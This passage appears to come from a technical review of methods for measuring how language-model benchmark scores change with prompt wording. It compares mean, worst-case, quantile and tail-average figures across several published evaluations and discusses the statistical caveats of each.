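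Thakur and colleagues also asked how many rewrites of a question an evaluator needs. They drew smaller random sets of rewrites and counted the questions on which at least one rewrite flipped the verdict in either direction. One rewrite flipped 30% of the questions that flipped under the full set, five flipped 74%, eight flipped 88% and ten flipped 93%. They say the curve flattens well before the full set. But the percentages are relative to the full set, so the curve has to reach 100% there, no matter how many more questions a larger set would have flipped.

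This analysis doesn't quite match the rest of the paper. It puts the full budget at roughly 13 wordings per question instead of 20.2. It also reports that 67.2% of questions flipped, but the average gap of 74.7 points implies 74.7%, because the gap is by definition the share of questions with at least one flip. The curve may come from a smaller set of wordings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 13 is right, the share of questions that flipped was still rising between ten wordings and the full set, though more slowly than at the start. It went from about 62.5% to 67.2%, or about 1.5 points per extra wording.

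To check whether their results depended on the models used to run the test, Thakur and colleagues repeated it with different generators, validators and judges. The ranking of models by fragility barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 or more. But the average share of questions lost to rewriting fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, which narrows the average gap between best and worst from 74.7 points to between 60 and 62. They describe these shifts as within their confidence intervals, but the intervals are at most 4.4 points either way, and the share of questions lost fell by as much as 11.9 points. Most of the change came when they replaced the validator and the judge together, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

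No human checked the rewrites or the verdicts, and Thakur and colleagues call this the most important open question about their numbers. Their own example shows why checking matters. The original problem gives the thicknesses of four books and asks for the total. One rewrite turned it into a series of smaller questions, such as how much thinner the third book is than the second. The abridged version in the paper contains none of the measurements, and Phi-4 answered that it had insufficient information. After this kind of rewriting, 48.9% of previously correct answers were marked wrong, more than for any other kind. With added whitespace, the figure was 11.7%. Whitespace rarely changes a question's meaning, so at least some of the measured sensitivity is probably real.

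Faghih and colleagues provide a useful check on BenchDrift's results because they also tested GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, using paraphrases that people mostly judged equivalent to the originals. The model scored 94.0% on the original wordings, close to the 94.8% in BenchDrift, but it got 66.9% of questions right under every wording, compared with 38.0% in BenchDrift. Faghih and colleagues used about nine wordings per question, including the original, so BenchDrift's figure should be lower.

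The formula for $W(k)$ gives a rough limit on how far the figure would fall with more wordings. It falls fastest if every question is equally fragile, in which case 66.9% at nine wordings would become about 55% at 14 and 40% at 21. The real fall would be smaller, because the questions are not equally fragile. The model's average accuracy over all the wordings was 89.1%, and if those failures had been spread evenly, it would have answered only about a third of the questions correctly under all nine. The extra wordings therefore explain only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from BenchDrift's more unusual rewrites, invalid ones, or both. Until someone checks the rewrites by hand, 38.0% is weak evidence about how GPT-OSS-20B handles ordinary paraphrases.

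### Searched minimums and proven bounds

Most wordings in a random sample are ones that the model handles well. A search uses earlier results to choose what to try next, so it usually finds a lower minimum score in the same number of runs. The FormatSpread algorithm of Sclar and colleagues searches prompt formats this way. *SPARTA* (2025) applies a search to models that outline the part of an image that a sentence describes. After an attack produces candidate sentences, the evaluator removes duplicates and any candidate that doesn't lower the model's score, then checks which of the rest are valid paraphrases. The result comes from the valid paraphrase with the largest relative drop in score.

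The validity check matters more in a worst-case search than in a random sample. A sentence that has lost part of its meaning is likely to lower the score, so a search for low scores will tend to select such sentences even if they are rare among the candidates. In one example from *SPARTA*, a paraphrase describes a sauce so vaguely that the description could also fit oil or dressing, but language models still rated the paraphrase as valid. A person should therefore read the selected wordings, which is feasible because there is at most one per question.

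A minimum found by search has no known quantile level, because the share of the population below it is unknown and could be a tenth or a millionth. The minimum also depends on the search method and budget, so comparing a searched minimum for one model with a sampled minimum for another is meaningless.

One valid wording on which the model fails proves that the worst case is a failure, but a search that finds no such wording doesn't prove that the model is robust, because it might have stopped too early or looked in the wrong places. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out this asymmetry mathematically in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. In their setting, a finite search agrees with the theoretical worst case if the candidates cover the neighbourhood of the original text densely enough.

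They also derive a condition under which no paraphrase can change a classifier's verdict. The classifier turns each text into a point in a space of many dimensions, and a boundary in that space separates the two verdicts. A second model measures how far a paraphrase departs from the original meaning. Let $\eta$ be the largest departure that still counts as a paraphrase, and let $\gamma$ be the distance from the original text's point to the boundary. Let $\lambda^*$ be the largest ratio, over all directions of small change, between the squared movement of the classifier's point and the squared movement in meaning. An allowed paraphrase can move the point by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, so the verdict cannot change if

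$$\gamma > \eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}.$$

This condition is conservative because it assumes that the most damaging change moves directly toward the boundary. However, it relies on a linear approximation that holds only for small changes, and it treats text as continuous. It also counts as a paraphrase whatever the second model places close to the original, which may differ from what a reader would accept. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply the condition to FinBERT, a small model that classifies the sentiment of financial text. They don't extend it to models that write free-form answers, so it gives no guarantee for a chat assistant. Anyone who reports a guaranteed worst case for a chat assistant should state which finite set of wordings they tested completely.

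### Distance to the first failure

A minimum shows that some wording fails but not how much that wording differs from the original. Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure the smallest change that causes a failure. They paraphrase the description of a programming task by replacing words with others of similar meaning, then test the paraphrases in order of increasing distance from the original. A paraphrase fails if the model's program for it behaves differently from its program for the original description. Testing stops at the first failure, and if no paraphrase fails, they generate more and continue. The model's score is the average distance to the first failure over all tasks, so a higher score means a more robust model.

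The tests covered Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama2-13B and Falcon 7B, all several years old, on 900 Java tasks. Each task took fewer than 17 model queries on average. The first failure typically came after two or three words were replaced with close neighbours. The average Euclidean distance to that failure, measured between numerical representations of the texts, was 0.53 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Codex, 0.41 for Falcon and 0.40 for Llama2. Failures came sooner on more complex tasks.

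Ghosh Paul and colleagues prove that the measured distance is exact if every paraphrase is valid and the set includes every possible paraphrase up to the first failure. They acknowledge that neither condition can be formally proven. Missing paraphrases make the distance too long, just as untested wordings make a sampled minimum too high. Invalid paraphrases make it too short, which is the greater worry here because the method replaces words without regard to context. For example, "replace a specified character with another character" can become "replace a specified protagonist while another character". The researchers include such sentences deliberately, because users make mistakes too, but a model that writes a different program for that sentence hasn't necessarily misread it.

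The result also depends on the distance metric. Of the ten tested, only one, which uses a language model to score similarity of meaning, showed a statistically significant difference between Gemini Pro and each of the other three models. Two metrics showed no significant difference between any of the models. A failure means a change from the model's own first program, so a model that writes the same wrong program every time looks robust. The measure suits developers who want to know how carefully they must phrase a request. It doesn't estimate how many users will see a failure, because users' wordings may not be close to the benchmark's.

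### When to report a worst case

One argument for worst-case figures is that a high average doesn't help a user whose wording gets poor results. Faghih and colleagues point out that wording varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so the same people may get poor results repeatedly. They can't easily avoid this, because bad wordings are hard to recognise. Cao and colleagues tried to predict which wordings would do badly from the probability the model assigned to the text and from the model's internal states, with little or no success. When they showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it more, it chose correctly 59% of the time. The other three models they asked were close to chance.

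The case for worst-case figures is stronger when someone chooses the wording to cause a failure. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works, so the average over ordinary wordings is a poor measure of the risk. The relevant figure is the lowest score found by searching over wordings, with a search budget at least as large as the attacker's. Severe harms justify a similar approach even without an attacker. If one wording of a question about drug doses produces a dangerous answer, the developer needs to know about it, even if the model answers the other wordings well.

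The main objection to worst-case figures is that they require a model to answer all twenty versions of a question correctly, when no user sends all twenty. This is a real limit on what the figures mean. In the GSM8K data of Faghih and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B failed on at least one wording of 33.1% of the questions, but on only 10.9% of wordings on average. The first figure measures how widespread the weakness is, while the second is closer to a user's chance of getting a wrong answer. Reporting only the first will make the model look much less reliable in ordinary use than it is.

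Worst-case figures can also cluster so close to zero that they no longer distinguish between models. In tests by Thakur and colleagues on MATH-Hard, Granite-34B-Code and Mistral-7B both had a worst case of 0.0%, although their reported accuracies were 19.4% and 9.0%. Using fewer wordings per question spreads the figures out. This is legitimate if every model gets the same number of wordings and the report includes that number, since no value of $k$ short of the whole population of wordings gives the true minimum.

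Averages can hide real improvements in the worst case. Cao and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat combine its predictions across all the wordings of a request, so that every wording received the same answer. The average win rate rose by only 2.18 points, but the worst-case win rate rose from 9.38% to 31.36%. Part of that gain is built into the test, because the worst case covers the same wordings that the model combined. A user's new wording might lead to a different answer. The method also multiplies the amount of computation, and it lowered the average win rate of Llama-2-13B-chat by 6.71 points.

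The hardest objection to answer is that a failing wording nobody sends lowers the minimum as much as one that a tenth of users send. This is appropriate for a system under attack, where the attacker decides which wordings are common, but it is a defect in ordinary use. Adding wordings makes the defect worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a strange one. An evaluator who wants to describe a bad but realistic case should report a quantile, choosing what share of wordings falls below it instead of letting the number of paraphrases decide.

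## Quantile and tail-average figures

A quantile figure, such as the 5th percentile, gives the model's score on a bad wording rather than the worst one. Testing more wordings makes the quantile more precise but, unlike with a minimum, does not tend to lower it. A tail average is the mean score over the worst 5% of wordings, or another stated share.

### Success on all but a stated share

Researchers in control theory and operations research have long set aside a small share of the worst cases. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, applied this idea to image classifiers. An ordinary classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail after tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. Training against the most damaging changes helps, but it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues proposed an intermediate standard, probabilistic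 robustness, which requires the correct label on all but a share $\rho$ of the allowed changes. They argued that a few rare changes account for most of the loss in accuracy that comes from training for the worst case.

The standard carries over to wordings. If the model succeeds on a share $s_i$ of the wordings of question $i$, the question passes when $s_i$ is at least $1-\rho$. The share of questions that pass is

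$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\,s_i \ge 1-\rho\,],$$

which Robey and colleagues call quantile accuracy. With $\rho$ at zero, this is the question-level worst case over the whole wording population. The table applies it to the three invented models with 95% mean accuracy from the discussion of worst-case figures.

| How the model's failures are spread | Worst case over 20 wordings | $\rho$ = 1% | $\rho$ = 5% | $\rho$ = 10% |
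|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question succeeds on 95% of wordings | 36% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the questions always succeed, half succeed on 90% of wordings | 56% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% of questions always succeed, 5% always fail | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The true values in the last three columns don't depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries, but a small sample makes the estimates less precise. If a model succeeds on exactly 95% of the population of wordings for a question, a sample of 20 wordings would exceed a 5% failure tolerance about a quarter of the time.

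Quantile accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ sharply. Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and allowed each pixel to change by about 3% of its range. The table gives results for three of the ten methods.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct after a search for a damaging change |
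|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against worst-case changes (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Their own method, in the bottom row, had the highest quantile accuracy of the ten, as expected from its design, and the lowest accuracy after a search. More interestingly, nearly every image has a damaging change, yet for most images such changes make up at most 1% of those allowed. A random change is therefore unlikely to damage most images, but an attacker can still choose one that does.

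Robey and colleagues could treat every allowed change to an image as equally likely. Wordings have no such neutral distribution, so the evaluator has to choose one and state it.

### PromptEval

The main obstacle to computing template-level quantiles is the number of model answers required. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so scoring one model on all of them under 100 templates takes 1.4 million answers. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the distribution of the 100 scores from a small fraction of those answers.

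The evaluator starts with a fixed pool of templates and a budget of template–question pairs to run. PromptEval chooses the pairs one at a time. It picks a template at random from those with the fewest answers so far, then a question at random from the least-used questions not yet paired with that template. This spreads the answers evenly over templates and questions, whereas drawing pairs at random would leave some templates with hardly any answers.

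Next comes a statistical model from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. Templates take the place of students. The probability of a correct answer to question $i$ under template $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is higher for templates that help the language model more and $\beta_i$ is higher for harder questions. If $\theta_j$ exceeds $\beta_i$ by 1, the probability is 73%. A few answers per template say little about each $\theta_j$ separately. The better versions of PromptEval therefore calculate $\theta_j$ from features of the template, such as its line breaks and colons or a numerical representation of its text, so that similar templates share evidence. Fitting the model takes a few seconds on a laptop.

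PromptEval then fills in the missing cells with the fitted probabilities. Suppose a template has answers to 20 of 100 questions, 12 of them correct, and the fitted probabilities for the other 80 add up to 60. Its estimated score is $(12+60)/100$, or 72%. The raw average of 12 out of 20 is 60%, but those 20 questions may have been harder than the rest. PromptEval estimates a score this way for every template, then sorts the scores and takes their quantiles. With 100 templates, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest score.

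Polo and colleagues report accurate quantiles over 100 MMLU templates using only as many answers as two ordinary one-template evaluations, a fiftieth of the number needed for a full evaluation. They analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately, using 15 open models. A subject averages about 250 questions, so this comes to about five answers per template. Raw averages of five answers are too noisy to be useful here. For a template with a true score of 75%, they have a standard deviation of 19 points, so the lowest of 100 such averages would mostly reflect bad luck. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, generally did much better than raw averages on MMLU and two other benchmarks. About 200 answers were enough for an accurate median, but extreme percentiles usually needed more. PromptEval's advantage over raw averages was smaller when the pool had a fifth as many templates.

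The method can also measure sensitivity to a judge model's instructions. Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of a judging prompt and estimated the resulting scores of four language models from about 2% of the possible judgements. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the versions.

"Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs" suggests reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as low-end performance for a user who knows nothing about prompt engineering. The 5th percentile fits that user only loosely. The paper's MMLU templates were generated with the approach of Sclar and colleagues, which varies things like separators and spacing, and novices differ from experts in more than formatting. A template-level score also describes someone who uses the same template for every question.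 A user who words each question afresh gets a mixture of good and bad wordings, so their average is likely to be closer to the mean than to the 5th percentile. Their risk on any one question depends on question-level results.

It also matters whether a percentile refers to one subject or to the whole test. Within a subject, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. The gaps were much smaller after averaging over all subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first under every template.

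PromptEval can't supply question-level figures because its formula gives the template with the lowest $\theta_j$ the lowest chance of success on every question. A table filled in with this formula would make the question-level worst case equal to the template-level one, although real templates tend to fail on different questions. These differences mostly cancel in a whole-test average, so the formula distorts that average less.

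The theoretical guarantee is also limited. Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the numbers of templates and questions grow without limit, provided that the formula is correct. The proof doesn't bound the error of an estimate from 500 answers. The true quantiles are also those of the given pool, so although PromptEval makes it easier to cover a large pool, it can't correct one that doesn't resemble real use.

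### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

Because an estimate can be too high or too low, a developer who must promise that results won't be worse than a certain level needs a bound with a known chance of being wrong. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) provides such bounds for choosing a system prompt, the instruction that a developer adds to every user's request.

The method measures each answer with a loss, such as a toxicity rating, that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for worse answers. The 5th percentile of a score, where higher is better, therefore corresponds to the 95th percentile of a loss.

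The evaluator supplies candidate prompts, a sample of user requests and a loss function for scoring the answers. They also choose which summary of the losses to control (the mean, a quantile or a tail average), its highest acceptable value, and the acceptable probability of error. For each prompt, the method calculates an upper bound on the summary over the whole population of requests. It returns the prompts whose bound is within the limit, if there are any. With the stated confidence, the true value for every returned prompt is also within the limit.

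An organisation might require 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's answers have a toxicity below 0.05. Zollo and colleagues tested 20 prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, against this requirement using 3,500 requests. On separate test data, the prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful prompt that had met the requirement stayed within it.

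The bound allows for the possibility that the sample was lucky. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, one of the simplest versions, gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points for 3,500 requests at 95% confidence. If 94.6% of the sampled answers score below some toxicity value, then at least 92.5% of all answers do. The population's 92.5th percentile is therefore no higher than the sample's 94.6th percentile. This margin is for a single prompt, and checking 20 prompts at once requires a larger one. Zollo and colleagues used the Berk–Jones bound instead in this experiment.

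These bounds depend on the test requests coming independently from the same distribution as the requests in deployment, and on the model and the randomness of its decoding staying the same. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary requests, then tested it on requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The bound narrowly failed: it was 0.00078, and the actual median was 0.00083. They offer a correction for developers who have unscored examples of the new requests, as long as the distribution of losses for any given request hasn't changed. The corrected bound held, but at 0.01541 it was more than 18 times the actual median.

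Counting ten wordings of one question as ten separate cases breaks the independence condition, because results on the same question tend to be similar. Drawing one wording per question avoids this, but if answers are scored only as right or wrong, every loss is 0 or 1, and so is every percentile. It is usually better to treat each question as one case whose loss is the share of its sampled wordings that the model answers incorrectly.

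Distribution-free bounds of this kind are often much looser than they need to be. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tightens them by working out how a batch of new cases could compare with the cases already tested. The evaluator supplies $n$ old losses and the number $m$ of new cases. The old losses divide the scale into $n+1$ intervals, and each new loss falls into one of them. If old and new cases come independently from the same distribution, every possible set of counts of new losses per interval is equally likely. With three old losses and two new ones, there are ten possible sets of counts, and in four of them at least one new loss is above all the old ones.

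For each set of counts, the method sets every new loss to the top of its interval and calculates the quantile or tail average. An evaluator who wants 90% confidence takes the 90th percentile of these results. When there are too many sets of counts to list, a large random sample of them gives a close approximation.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on finding tumours in medical images, labelling objects in photographs and labelling emotions in Reddit comments. They used 200 old cases and 500 new ones, and adjusted each system to keep the average loss over the worst 20% of cases at or below 0.4. For the Reddit comments, this tail average was typically 0.139 away from the limit, compared with 0.336 under a Berk–Jones bound. It stayed within the limit in 92.5% of trials, against a target of 90%. The rate was 84.4% for a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that relies on large-sample approximations.

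These results suggest that a report could give a much less pessimistic bound from the same data, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the method on prompts or paraphrases. They also leave changes in the distribution of cases to future work, so their guarantee has the same weakness when users' requests change.

### What the tail average adds

A quantile depends on how many scores lie below it but not on how far below. The tail average does depend on how low they are. If $Q(u)$ is the score at quantile $u$, the tail average over the worst share $p$ is

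$$\frac{1}{p}\int_0^p Q(u)\,du.$$

The tail average over the worst 5% of 100 template scores is the mean of the five lowest. In the invented example below, the other 95 scores are the same for both models and average 80.

| | Five lowest scores | 5th percentile | Tail average, worst 5% | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58, 59, 59, 60, 60 | 60 | 59.2 | 79.0 |
| Model B | 5, 10, 20, 35, 60 | 60 | 26.0 | 77.3 |

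Both models have a 5th percentile of 60, and their means differ by less than two points. Only the tail average makes it obvious that model B is close to useless or much worse than model A under four of the 100 templates.

The same sensitivity makes the tail average easier to distort. Suppose one of the other 95 templates for model A is invalid and scores 0. The 5th percentile stays at 60, but the tail average drops from 59.2 to 47.2. An evaluator who reports a tail average should therefore read every wording in the tail to check that it is valid, as with a minimum.

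### SHARP

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) compare language models mainly by a tail average. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, all released before 2026, and collected one answer per prompt from each. Three judge models rated the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. A formula combines these ratings into one harm score on a logarithmic scale, and the tail average is the mean score over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45. The table shows seven of the models, and lower numbers are better.

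| Model | Mean harm score | Mean over worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

In the main results of Abhishek and colleagues, ranking the 11 models by tail average instead of mean changes only the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose tail averages are within about 8% of each other. The paper concludes that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but these results contain no such pair. The highest mean is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail average is only 5 times the lowest, although the paper describes the means as covering a comparatively narrow range. A tail average can reveal differences that a mean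 hides, as the example of models A and B shows, but it added little to the ranking here.

Tail averages depend on the scale of the scores. Abhishek and colleagues report the tail average of the combined harm score both before and after taking logarithms. Taking logarithms doesn't change which prompts are the worst 5%, but it gives more weight to the most extreme of them. Qwen3-235B has a slightly lower tail average than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original scale (0.967 against 0.971) and a higher one on the logarithmic scale. A quantile at the same level would have ranked the two models the same way on either scale, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

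The 901 prompts in SHARP are different questions, so SHARP doesn't measure robustness to paraphrase. A prompt can land in the tail because its subject is difficult rather than because its wording is unusual. To measure the effect of wording, an evaluator would need to test several wordings of each prompt, average the worst results within each prompt, and then combine those averages across prompts.

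Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out best. Abhishek and colleagues report that the ranking stays stable when they leave out judges, but they have no human ratings to compare with. They also note that a model can lower its harm score by refusing to answer. They recommend sorting models into tiers instead of relying on an exact ranking, because even with 901 prompts, the tail averages separated only 80% of model pairs with 95% confidence.

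### Choosing the level

One objection to all these figures is that there is no mathematical reason to choose 5% over 1% or 10%, yet the choice can decide the result. In the table of quantile accuracy, the model that succeeds on 95% of the wordings of every question scores 100% with a tolerance of 5% and 0% with a tolerance of 1%. A developer could calculate both and publish only the 100% without stating anything false.

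The usual remedy is to choose the level before seeing any results and to publish the reason for the choice. The expected number of affected users is often a good basis for it. If the wording population matches real use, a service that receives a million requests a day will get about 50,000 with wordings that score below the 5th percentile. That may be acceptable for a film recommender but not for a service that answers medical questions. Evaluators can also recalculate the figure at neighbouring levels without running the model again. Abhishek and colleagues did this for the worst 10%, 5% and 2.5% of prompts and found the ranking highly stable.

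A more serious objection is that a quantile figure leaves out the severity of failures rarer than the chosen level. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can ignore changes with a large loss if they are rare enough. Reporting the tail average next to the quantile includes these failures but can still dilute them. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers, and the worst 5% consist of one catastrophic answer with a loss of 1 and 49 answers with a loss of 0.1. The tail average is 0.118, only slightly above the 0.1 it would be if all 50 answers had a loss of 0.1. If a single failure of some kind would be unacceptable, the report should count and describe such failures separately. Failures too rare to appear in the sample need other methods.

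Instead of relying on a single level, an evaluator can report the whole quantile curve, which plots the score at every level from 0% to 100%. For the five templates in the small table at the start, the curve is flat at 0.65 up to the 20% mark, steps up to 0.70 until 40%, and so on to 0.85. It runs from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right. Its average height is the mean, and its average height over the leftmost 5% is the 5% tail average.

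If one model's quantile curve is above another's everywhere, that model has the better mean and the better quantile and tail average at every level. If the curves cross, the ranking by quantile changes where they cross. The curves of models A and B would coincide from the 5% mark rightward and separate sharply to the left of it, so a reader could see the difference that the 5th percentile doesn't show.

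The bounds of Zollo and colleagues suit this kind of chart because each one covers the whole curve. An evaluator can read any number of quantiles and tail averages from the bounded curve, and the stated confidence still applies to all of them together. If the evaluator instead computed a separate 95% bound at each of ten levels, the chance that at least one is wrong could be well above 5%.

A report that shows a curve still needs a level chosen in advance, because people will quote one number from the curve and may pick the most flattering. Where there is no room for a chart, a short table can list the scores at 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The table should also give the number of wordings, since the scores at the lowest levels may depend on very few wordings. For example, with 100 templates, the 1st percentile is the minimum.

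## How the choice of figure changes the conclusion

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to answer its customers' questions. Model A answers every question correctly under 95% of its wordings. Model B answers 90% of the questions correctly under every wording and the other 10% under none. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, which keep the arithmetic simple.

| Figure | Model A | Model B | Better |
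|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 95% | 90% | A |
| 5th percentile of per-question success | 95% | 0% | A |
| Median of per-question success | 95% | 100% | B |
| Tail average, worst 20% of questions | 95% | 50% | A |
| Right under both of 2 wordings | 90.25% | 90% | A |
| Right under all of 3 wordings | 86% | 90% | B |
| Right under all of 20 wordings | 36% | 90% | B |

A's share right under all of $k$ wordings is $0.95^k$, which drops below B's constant 90% at the third wording.

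The mean is the figure to use for estimating how many answers will be wrong. If each customer asks one question once, and the questions and wordings resemble those in the test, A gets 5 in 100 wrong and B gets 10.

The 5th percentile shows that B can't answer some questions at all. Customers with one of those questions get a wrong answer however they phrase it, and if the questions share a subject, such as refunds, B is useless for that subject. But the 5th percentile gives little idea of how many such questions there are, since it would be zero whether B failed on 6% of all questions or 60%. B's per-question success rate jumps from 0% to 100% just above the 10th percentile, so the 15th percentile would favour B. The tail average favours A at every level, because the questions it averages for B always include some or all of the failures.

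The share of questions answered correctly under all 20 wordings matters most to a company that has to treat its customers alike. If 20 customers ask about the same rule in their own words, A gives at least one of them a wrong answer on 64% of questions, and B does so on only 10%. But on those 10%, B gives all 20 customers a wrong answer, while A gives a wrong answer to one in 20 on average.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Testing one wording of each question is enough to find everything B gets wrong, and the company can send those questions to its staff. A's failures are harder to find, but voting can correct many of them. If A answers three wordings of a question and the company keeps the majority verdict, accuracy rises to 99.3%, as long as its errors on the three wordings are independent. Voting doesn't help B, because when B gets a question wrong, it gets every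 wording wrong.

### Reversals in published results

Cao and colleagues scored models on eleven wordings of each request, using win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. In their results, the order of two models depends on which figure is reported.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 29.57% | 31.04% | 8.73% | 62.38% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.23% | 29.18% | 9.38% | 54.86% |

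Gemma has the higher win rate on average and on the best wording, while Llama has the higher win rate on the original and worst wordings. Sampling error could easily explain the reversal between average and worst. The table has no confidence intervals, and percentages elsewhere in the paper are consistent with a test of about 100 requests. At that size, Llama's 0.65-point lead on the worst wording would be two standard errors only if the per-request difference between the models had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The real standard deviation is almost certainly larger, because the win rate on a single request can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

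Gemma's 1.86-point lead on the average is not secure either. It would be secure only if the standard deviation were about 9 points or less. Judging by the spreads that Cao and colleagues report, chance differences in which eleven wordings a request has contribute about 7 points by themselves. Each model is also better at some requests than others, which adds to the variation. The other five models score 4.22% to 5.44% on the worst wording, although their averages range from 15.27% to 23.97%.

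Thakur and colleagues used more questions, 500 per benchmark. On GSM8K, Granite-3.3-8B scores 86.2% on the original wordings and Llama-3.1-8B scores 82.6%. When a question counts as correct only if the model also gets every rewrite right, Llama leads with 18.8% to Granite's 15.2%. Both gaps are 3.6 points. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.5 points on the first gap and 4.7 on the second, so chance could account for either lead.

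A paired test might be more sensitive, because both models answered the same questions. It uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. A gap of 3.6 points is 18 of the 500 questions, which would be statistically significant if there were no more than about 84 such questions.

The evidence that the gap between Granite and Llama changed is stronger than the evidence that either model leads. At least one rewrite turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 71.0% of the questions for Granite and 63.8% for Llama. That is a difference of 7.2 points, and the paper's confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 5.8 points. Granite started with more correct answers, but it also kept a smaller share of them, 18% against 23%. So Granite's advantage probably shrinks under rewriting, but these results don't establish that it becomes a disadvantage.

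The choice of figure makes a clearer difference on MMLU. Granite scores 64.4% on the original wordings and Mistral-7B scores 54.8%, a gap of about three standard errors, but in the worst case they are about level, at 13.6% and 14.2%. A buyer who saw only the original scores would think Granite clearly better, but would have no reason to prefer it on the worst-case scores. Outright reversals are less common. On GSM8K, only three of the 28 pairs of models change order between the original and worst-case figures, and in all three the original scores were within 4 points of each other.

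### Rankings by mean, maximum and combined score

Mizrahi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper proposed separate figures for separate purposes, tested 20 models, all now old, on 39 tasks. For two of their three benchmarks they had roughly 200 valid instruction templates per task. Besides the mean and maximum template scores, they proposed a combined score for platforms that host many different applications:

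$$\text{combined} = \text{maximum}\times\bigl(1-(\text{maximum}-\text{mean})\bigr).$$

On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum score of any model, 0.74. Their means were only 0.17 and 0.15, which gives combined scores of 0.32 and 0.30. A model that scored 0.50 under every template would have a lower maximum than either model but a higher mean and combined score.

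The combined score can rank a model higher for doing worse on its best template. A model with the same mean as Vicuna (0.15) but a lower maximum (0.58) would score 0.33, compared with Vicuna's 0.30. Reporting the mean and maximum separately avoids this.

For most tasks, the three best models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the three best by mean or maximum. Rankings also varied between templates. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, the average correlation between two templates' rankings ranged from about 0.27 to 0.54. On one harder task, a model called T0pp came first under one template and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues chose that pair from thousands because its rankings agreed least, and they scored each template on only 100 questions, so chance probably exaggerates the disagreement. Chance can't explain the gap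 between a maximum of 0.74 and a mean of 0.17, though rigid scoring might explain part of it.

Removing invalid paraphrases by hand hardly changed the rankings, with Kendall's tau between 0.95 and 0.99 on average, so Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that evaluators may be able to skip the manual check. Skipping it is reasonable for the mean and maximum, but they didn't test a minimum, which a single invalid template can determine.

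Later research found much steadier rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. It built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking the original wording or a paraphrase for each question, then ranked the models by their median score across the versions. On every benchmark, Kendall's tau between this ranking and the ranking on the original questions was above 0.9.

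Absolute scores fell when the questions were reworded. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the reworded versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts don't show how large the drops were. Each score averages over thousands of questions, so a model's 1,000 scores on the reworded versions are close together, and even a small drop leaves its original score above them.

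The high rank correlation is of limited use to someone choosing between similar models. Average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of models that far apart. Among 34 models, a tau of 0.9 still allows about 28 of the 561 pairs to change order. Those pairs would tend to be closely matched models, which are often the ones a buyer is deciding between.

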